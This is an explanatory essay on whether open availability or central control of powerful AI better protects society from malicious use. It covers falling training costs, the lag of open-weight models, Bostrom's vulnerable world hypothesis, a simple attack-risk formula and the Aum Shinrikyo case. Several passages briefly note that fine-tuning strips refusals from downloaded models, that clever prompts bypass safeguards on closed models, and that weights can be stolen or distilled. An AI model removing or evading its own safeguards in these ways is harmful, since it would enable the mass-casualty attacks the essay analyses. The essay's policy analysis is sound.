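# Open Access or Central Control: Protecting Civilisation from Malicious Use of Superintelligence

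## The question and the terms it rests on

Open access and central control are two broad answers to the question of how a society can protect itself once private individuals can build or obtain artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to help them kill on a mass scale. Advocates of open access want powerful AI to be widely available, partly so that defenders have it as well as attackers. Advocates of central control want a state, a group of states or a world authority to decide who may build it. Many proposals combine the two.

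People usually discuss the problem in terms of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built one yet, but the problem could arise before anybody does, because an attacker may need help in only one field, such as biology.

### The dilemma

The argument has four steps.

1. The cost of building AI with any given level of ability falls over time. AI that only a large company can afford to build today therefore comes within reach of small groups, and eventually of individuals.
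2. Some people want to do mass harm.
3. Powerful enough AI would let a few of those people, perhaps even one, do it, if society were no better defended than it is now.
4. So either society must become able to withstand the attempts, or fewer people must be able to make them.

The conclusion follows if one also grants that mass harm is worth preventing and that at least one of the people with both the desire and the ability to cause it will eventually try. The steps leading to the conclusion are open to dispute, some much more than others.

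The claim about cost concerns a fixed level of ability. The cost of matching last year's best system can fall even while the cost of building the best system rises every year. Developing a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Hardly any private group that wants to commit murder has that much money, so the argument depends on the cost falling. If it stopped falling while dangerous systems were still very expensive, the argument would fail at its first step.

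Hardly anyone disputes that some people want to cause mass harm. On 20 March 1995, five men from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, left bags of a liquid nerve agent on Tokyo subway trains. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) report in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, and that the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. A government can try to reduce the number of such people or deter them, but threatening them with ruin does little if ruin is what they want. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause devastation.

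Most of the disagreement is about whether AI would let a few people succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar worry about technology in general the "vulnerable world hypothesis". The qualification about present defences matters a great deal, because defenders get AI too. Spreading AI widely could be how society comes to withstand attacks if AI strengthens defenders faster than attackers, but it makes things worse if attackers gain faster. Which side gains faster is a factual question that the argument does not settle, and the answer may differ between computer security and disease.

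The ability to withstand attacks is usually called societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues use the term for how well a society can resist a shock, keep working during it, recover afterwards and adapt so that the next one does less damage. Against an engineered disease, that could mean companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, networks that detect outbreaks early, and stockpiles of vaccines. Screening DNA orders already limits what people can do, though it restricts materials rather than AI, so the line between withstanding attacks and preventing them is blurry in practice. A government can also do both. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend combining better biosecurity with restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers.

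The dilemma also assumes that the AI does what its holder wants, which some people doubt. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of catastrophe from AI, said that a superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. On that view, a well-meaning builder is about as dangerous as a malicious one, and a government's own project is no safer than a cult's. Malicious use is a separate danger that would remain even if researchers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, because an attacker would want an obedient superintelligence.

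### Training, weights and compute

Developers train modern AI models by feeding a program huge amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Each weight sets the strength of a connection inside the model, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a file, which people can copy like any other. Anyone who has the file can run or change the model without asking the developer.

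Compute means both the calculation needed to train and run AI models and the chips that perform it. The main stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Running the finished model also takes compute, but much less than training it.

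Fine-tuning and distillation are both cheaper than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which can improve it at a task such as legal drafting but can also remove its tendency to refuse requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets people with less money catch up, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time), because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

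A closed model is available only through its developer's service, such as a chatbot or a connection for other companies' software. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most open-weight models, including Meta's Llama models, are not open source, although journalists often call them that. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters little for malicious use, because the weights are what an attacker needs and a licence will not stop him from using them.

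### Three things that "open availability" can mean

People describe AI as open or widely available when everyone may use a service, when everyone may download the weights, or when anyone can afford to train a model. These three situations leave very different options to whoever wants to stop an attack.

If he works through a company's service, the company can look for signs of what he is doing, block his requests and suspend his account. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay in favour of openness, grants closed providers this advantage. Their control is imperfect, though they can still cut off access. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that users get round some of the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts. A suspended customer may also come back under another name.

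Now suppose he has downloaded the weights. The developer cannot take them back or see what he does with them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, write that users can also bypass such models' built-in safeguards through fine-tuning. A later safety fix reaches him only if he chooses to install it. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but other copies keep circulating. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another, so deleting a copy from one website would not have stopped the model from spreading.

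Finally, suppose he can afford to train his own model. Even if every AI company kept its weights secret and closed his accounts, he would still have a model that nobody had taught to refuse. The only options left are to control what he needs for training (chips, electricity, data, skilled people) or to find him.

Openness of one kind does not guarantee the others, either. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, points out that a published model may need so much compute that many researchers cannot run it. It also notes that a simple user interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether open or closed. Such attackers may find a chatbot more useful than a file of weights.

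A developer can also lose control of a closed model's capabilities. A customer can collect the model's answers and distil them into a model that he controls. A thief can copy the weights, and stolen weights are as irretrievable as published ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but companies take the possibility seriously. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that his main reasons were to improve the security around its weights and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

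Much of the public argument fails to separate these meanings. The 2026 dispute over open weights is about downloading. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls for a ban on models that fail a government safety review, and opponents answer that published weights spread around the world within minutes. Neither position addresses people who train their own models. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasting a future in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Power might count as decentralised in his sense if a billion people had accounts at one company, or they might need to have the weights on their own machines. The company could cut off an attacker only in the first case.

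### Three degrees of central control

"Central control" is just as vague. It can mean licensing by a single state, a treaty among states or a world government. The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask where a determined builder could go to escape the controls.

A licensing state requires permission to train or publish models above some threshold, and punishes people who proceed without it. Its authority stops at the border, so a builder can move abroad. The United States has no such requirement. TVW describes a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, with no industry-wide mandate. Some politicians want much stricter controls. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence in November 2026. A ban is a licensing system that issues no licences,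 so a builder could also escape it by moving abroad.

Under a treaty, several states agree on common limits and each enforces them at home, perhaps with inspections by the others. To avoid the limits, the builder needs a country that never signed or one that signed but doesn't enforce them. Governments can refuse to join, and those that join can usually withdraw.

A world government stands above states and can enforce its rules inside a state that objects, so no one can escape them by moving to another country. This comes close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent any challenge to its control. His term also covers a single dominant AI or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, but it excludes a world government too weak to put down a rival. A singleton could be a democracy or a tyranny.

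Agreements among companies fall short of all of these. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Companies can also centralise AI without any state taking part. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI will mediate all the information people take in. That worry applies to a few dominant firms as much as to a government.

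The degree of control a regime imposes is separate from how closely it has to watch people to enforce it. A state that can enforce licensing by inspecting a few dozen large data centres intrudes on almost nobody. If people can train a dangerous model in a garage, enforcing the same licence means inspecting private garages. Falling training costs therefore change how intrusive each degree of control would be, even if the law stays the same.

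Control and availability can also be combined. A state could license large training runs, forbid publishing the most capable weights, and let every adult use the resulting models through a monitored service. Whether this counts as open access or central control depends on which kind of availability is meant.

### Superintelligence is still hypothetical

Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. There is no agreed test for whether someone has built it, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes. Estimates of when it will arrive have shortened. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in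 November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) summarises his view that models no longer lack intelligence so much as specialised know-how, infrastructure and experimentation. He was writing just after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude; mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang's forecast calls for some caution because he runs AI at a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

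All the evidence on what attackers and defenders can do with AI therefore comes from weaker systems, and it can make the danger from superintelligence look smaller or larger than it is. If a chatbot gives beginners little help with laboratory work in an experiment, that is weak reassurance about a system far better than any biologist. A successful attack with today's tools may be equally weak evidence that defence will fail, since future defenders will have stronger tools too. Findings about people and institutions probably carry over better. How long a hospital takes to install a security update depends on its staff, budget and old equipment, and a more capable model elsewhere does not by itself speed that up.

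## How training powerful AI becomes cheap enough for private builders

The dilemma starts from the claim that training powerful AI will become cheap enough for private builders, and the cost of training some kinds of AI has already fallen sharply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Private builders can also avoid most of the training cost by copying a model that somebody else paid for, or by getting more out of a weaker model they already have.

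### How a capability spreads

Once a large company trains the first model with some dangerous ability, the cost of training a second model with the same ability starts to fall. Researchers find better algorithms and prepare better training data, so the same result takes less computation, and chip makers sell more computation per dollar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain from algorithms at about 3 times a year and the gain from chips at about 1.3 times. Multiplied together, these gains would cut the cost each year to roughly a quarter of the previous year's level.

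Pilz and colleagues call the combined improvement an increase in compute efficiency and say it has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability as its price falls. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same money. In their example, a company that spends heavily on compute gets a new ability first, a smaller firm gets it later and an individual gets it last, by which time the company has something better. The curves they draw to show this are illustrative and not based on data. The argument holds as long as all three benefit from the same improvements and extra performance is still worth having.

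Small developers can sometimes catch up with leading companies because further improvement at a task is worth very little. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so there is little to gain from a better one. The same could happen with a dangerous task. Once a model can guide someone through every step of making a weapon, a stronger model adds little for that person, and a leading company's advantage matters only if the company can use it for defence.

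Distillation can reduce the compute needed for training much faster than ordinary algorithmic progress does. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT. This small language model kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3 per cent of the compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, they would take about three years to save as much. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

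When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without paying to train it. They pay to run it and, if they want to remove its refusals, for some fine-tuning. Someone who steals weights also avoids the cost of training, and could get a model on the day it is finished, even if its developer thinks it too dangerous to release. Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal weights.

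Models can also become more capable after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes gains from using more computation each time the model answers, from building software around it, and from giving it special assets such as secret data. Within limits, extra computation at the time of use can make up for a smaller training run. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the system found a previously unknown software flaw. Anyone can copy such a system once its design is public. Secret data is less of a worry because few private attackers have any.

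Distributed training removes the need to put all the chips for a large training run in one place. Developers usually keep them together because the chips must constantly exchange results. Distributed training instead splits the run among machines in several places, connected by slower networks. The run still needs as much calculation, and chips waste time waiting for one another. Pilz and colleagues note that such bottlenecks already cause trouble when developers spread training across ever larger clusters. Distributed training therefore helps people who can rent or pool chips but can't build a data centre, though it does more to make a run harder to find than to make it cheaper.

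### How long the fall takes

If the cost of a training run falls by a constant factor g each year, a run that costs C0 today will cost C0 divided by g^t after t years. Setting that equal to a target cost C1 and solving for t gives

years = ln(C0 / C1) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a run that falls from $1 billion to $1 million, C0/C1 is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 6.9. Everything then depends on g.

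Published estimates of g vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) estimated about 3 from data on models up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer data and a different method, and its central estimate was 6. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got the highest figures, 16 or 60 depending on how he averaged his results, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

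| Yearly factor g | Source | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and others | 6.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.9 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.7 |

These factors leave out cheaper chips. If chips also improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, the time falls from 6.3 years to 5.1. Cheaper chips alone would take 26 years to make training cheap enough for private builders, so the worry about them is mostly about progress in algorithms and data.

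The formula also covers only the compute for the final training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that large runs are hard to engineer and that owning the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. A private group would have to find skilled people and pay for failed experiments, and these estimates don't show that those costs fall as quickly as the cost of the final run.

### Why the estimates differ so much

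Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the factor comes out at about 6.

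The weak point is k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain most of the progress, and the estimated rate rises sharply. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50, where 1 means the compute needed for a given capability doesn't fall at all. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

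Scher, at MIRI, used a simpler method. For each level of capability, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope across levels implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, while an average with weights he chose himself gives 60-fold. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

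His figures are higher partly because they cover 2023 to 2025 and include the second stage of training, which the 2024 estimate of 3 leaves out. They also measure how little compute a follower needs to match an existing result. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and Epoch AI notes that the usual compute count omits the compute used to build the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for that reason.

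Trend lines fitted to a few data points can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI cites xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month apart with similar abilities, though GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. xAI probably used its compute inefficiently, but a line through these two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised the same concern, though three capability levels without such inefficient models still gave rates of 16 to 26 times per year.

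Private builders follow the leading companies, so the faster catch-up rates probably describe their position better than the slower ones. But those rates apply only while private builders have access to other people's models and methods. If the leading companies kept both to themselves, private builders would have to make the discoveries on their own.

The formula may also be less reliable for budgets as small as a million dollars, because some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of the measured progress has come from improvements like this, builders with small budgets benefit less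 than the headline rate suggests. The experiment used tiny models, so it is weak evidence about large ones. Better data probably explains much of the remaining progress.

The best guess in Epoch AI's post is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Using that range in the formula gives anything from ten years to less than two.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who downloads a model instead of training one has a much shorter wait. The wait depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

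Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

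Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would make it nearly eight months. Some of that difference may arise because private testers rely on outside companies to run open-weight models, and a poor setup can lower a model's score.

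The best figures for a specific danger are on cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

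AISI treats the network result as the weaker of the two because it used few network simulations, none of which had active defenders. It also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. These results do not show how long open-weight models would take to match those jumps.

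Later estimates of the lag are no shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber index in October 2026, and that open-weight models trailed by about 7 months on a test of following furniture assembly in September. These tests differ from AISI's, so they don't show that the gap grew over the summer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already measured a longer lag in April, when it put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple tools instead of the more elaborate software that developers train them to use.

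An average can also hide large gaps on the hardest tasks. The British and American institutes tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 on writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A student model can learn much of what its teacher does often without learning to do the hardest things its teacher can do.

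All these estimates fall between three and ten months, much shorter than the years shown in the cost table. The lag is short because companies with large budgets, many of them Chinese, choose to publish the models they train. If they stopped, the lag for new capabilities would immediately grow, and private builders would again have to pay for training themselves or steal a model.

### Owning a model and running it

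Someone with a downloaded model still needs chips to run it, though often not many. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) found from the scores of over 5,000 open models that the size needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. He suspects that developers have tuned many models to the tests, so the scores probably overstate how far real ability has spread.

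Puri also simulated the computing needs of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten older Nvidia chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would have been more than enough for any of them. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the work well enough, which he says is not fully proven. These crimes also do far less harm than mass killing. His results show that some harmful uses need hardly any compute. An attacker who only wants advice from a capable model may also need very little, since one copy of the model can give it.

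An attacker who wants thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws around the clock has to pay for every copy. Each copy can be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. But the attacker would have to compete with everyone else for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company with a data centre could run far more copies of the same model than the attacker could, and use them to defend itself.

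### Would superintelligence itself become cheap?

How soon private builders can afford to train a superintelligence depends partly on the starting price, which has been rising. Pilz and colleagues put the compute for GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The first superintelligence might therefore cost much more to train than any model today. From an illustrative starting price of $100 billion, the fall to $1 million would take 10.5 years if the price dropped by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3) and 2.8 years if it dropped by a factor of 60 (g = 60). A starting price a hundred times higher delays private builders by about four years at the slow rate and about one year at the fast rate.

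A private builder would also reach superintelligence years after whoever spent the $100 billion. Under the performance effect, the first developer would have had that time to build something stronger, and might use it to defend everyone else. This is a serious objection to the premise that cheap superintelligence means catastrophe, but it holds only where a stronger model can prevent or undo the harm done with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, because even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

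A private person could train a superintelligence only if he learned the methods, and leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. The savings would also have to continue at a scale nobody has yet reached and apply to whatever makes a superintelligence better than the best humans, which today's benchmarks may not measure. The finished model would also have to be cheap enough to run. Distillation wouldn't remove most of these requirements, because he would need a superintelligent teacher model and a way to collect its answers.

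AI itself could bring about some of these conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI may take over fairly early, after which the compute needed for a given capability could drop quickly. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding such savings. Whether outsiders could use them would depend on what its owner published and how well the owner guarded the rest. If the weights of a superintelligence leaked, nobody would need to train another, so only the cost of running it would matter.

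A narrow tool can cost far less to train than a general model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, which appeared in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools for biological design could help people develop weapons. An attacker with a narrow aim may need such a specialised model and a general one that is a year or two old, and he could afford both long before he could afford superintelligence.

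## Why a few malicious people can be enough

Nearly everyone who gets hold of a powerful AI model will use it harmlessly, however cheap it becomes, so the worry about malicious use is about the few who won't. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known account of how those few could be enough to wreck a civilisation.

### Bostrom's diagnosis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls do moderate harm or bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot uninvent a technology.

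Bostrom illustrates a black ball with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Bostrom imagines that anybody could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish. Even if the United States had banned nuclear physics, scientists abroad would have discovered the method. No government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

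The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

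1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when almost everyone abhors the crime.
2. States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when their own security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would help destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

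Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also describes dangers from states and from large numbers of ordinary people. Private malicious use falls under his Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it needs to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease in that year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, ruining a civilisation might take hundreds of attackers, but they wouldn't need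 to know about one another.

### A simple model

A rough formula shows what the danger depends on:

expected successful attacks per year = N × m × q

Suppose N people have the capability to carry out an attack, a fraction m of them try in a given year, and each attempt has a probability q of succeeding. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one success in t years is 1 − e^(−N × m × q × t).

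In an invented example, ten million people have the capability, one in ten million of them tries each year, and a tenth of attempts succeed. That gives one attempt and 0.1 successes a year, or two expected successes in 20 years. The chance of at least one success in that time is about 86 per cent, even though 9,999,999 of the ten million people make no attempt in an average year.

| Change to the invented example | Expected successes in 20 years | Chance of at least one |
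|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 86% |
| Half as many people try | 1 | 63% |
| A tenth as many people have the capability | 0.2 | 18% |
| A tenth as many have it, and a tenth as many attempts succeed | 0.02 | 2% |
| N × m × q falls by a factor of 200 | 0.01 | 1% |

Restricting access lowers N. Resilience lowers q and also the damage from each success, which the formula leaves out. To get the chance down to 1 per cent, restriction alone would have to cut the number of capable people from ten million to 50,000, while resilience alone would have to stop all but one attempt in 2,000. Cutting N by a factor of 20 and q by a factor of 10 gives the same result, and each looks less hopeless than a factor of 200. But N also rises as AI gets cheaper. If it rises tenfold, defenders must make attacks ten times less likely to succeed to keep the chance the same.

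The risk also depends on how long the vulnerability lasts. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can end once people have an affordable way to stop the attacks or limit the damage. If the vulnerability in the example lasted only two years, the chance of a successful attack would be 18 per cent.

Bostrom expects less from small improvements than the table implies. He thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, whereas halving the number who try reduces the chance of disaster in the table by about a quarter. The table counts a single success as the disaster, while Bostrom treats the number of attackers needed as unknown over several orders of magnitude, each about equally likely. Halving the residual then prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between half the residual and all of it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude,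 so the chance of that is about 10 per cent if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it covers six. The same reasoning applies to halving N or q, so it counts against modest measures of every kind.

### How many people would try

The least certain number is m. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If a tenth of them acted in a given year, m would be one in ten million, as in the example. He offers no data for the one-in-a-million estimate, only the argument that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will choose almost any action, however self-defeating. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish how large the fraction is, and at one in ten billion there would be only about one such person in the world.

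The fraction m must also depend on how terrible the act is. Bostrom points to hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, and says far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would take part in malicious hacking. Counting ordinary criminals, or even ordinary terrorists, would therefore overstate m for mass killing.

There is little direct evidence. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state groups to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon, which were Aum Shinrikyo's and the anthrax letters mailed to American journalists and politicians in 2001. Wanting such weapons is more common than trying to make them. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, according to Bostrom. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik recommended anthrax in his manifesto, though no evidence has emerged that he had any.

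There were two efforts in the roughly twenty years before Bleek wrote, or 0.1 a year. To get m, we would have to divide that rate by the number of people who had the capability, which nobody knows. m was one in a million if 100,000 people had it, and one in ten million if a million did. Aum Shinrikyo probably should not be counted among them, because it turned out not to have the capability.

### Aum Shinrikyo

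Most of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study based on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises it.

The cult grew out of a yoga studio that its leader, Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

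Aum had money, buildings and some relevant training. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 the cult sprayed large volumes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near Tokyo's main international airport, the parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill. In 1993 it tried anthrax, again without human casualties. It probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and Bleek thinks it would have failed at several later stages anyway. He puts much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing a job, such as how to work with bacteria, which the head of the programme had not learned from virology.

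The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon, releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It was willing to commit mass murder and kept trying after repeated failures. In the model, Aum made several attempts with a very low q. Bleek blames the failures about equally on bungling and the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept.

The police response to the cult is not reassuring. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the cult's buildings. The police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. They had done more good by accident in 1990, when they arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

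Only about a dozen members personally carried out the attacks and murders. The rank and file staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. If AI could replace that labour and advice, a dozen people might not need a cult, and without one they would be harder to notice.

### What happens when a weapon spreads

Aum is a single strange case, but Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, looks at what happened when whole populations gained access to a new weapon. Her book *Power to the People* (2019) presents "lethal empowerment", a theory of which technologies private groups will adopt for political violence. According to Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, she looks for technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and no longer cutting-edge. A year-old downloaded AI model fits this list fairly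 well if it is small enough to run cheaply.

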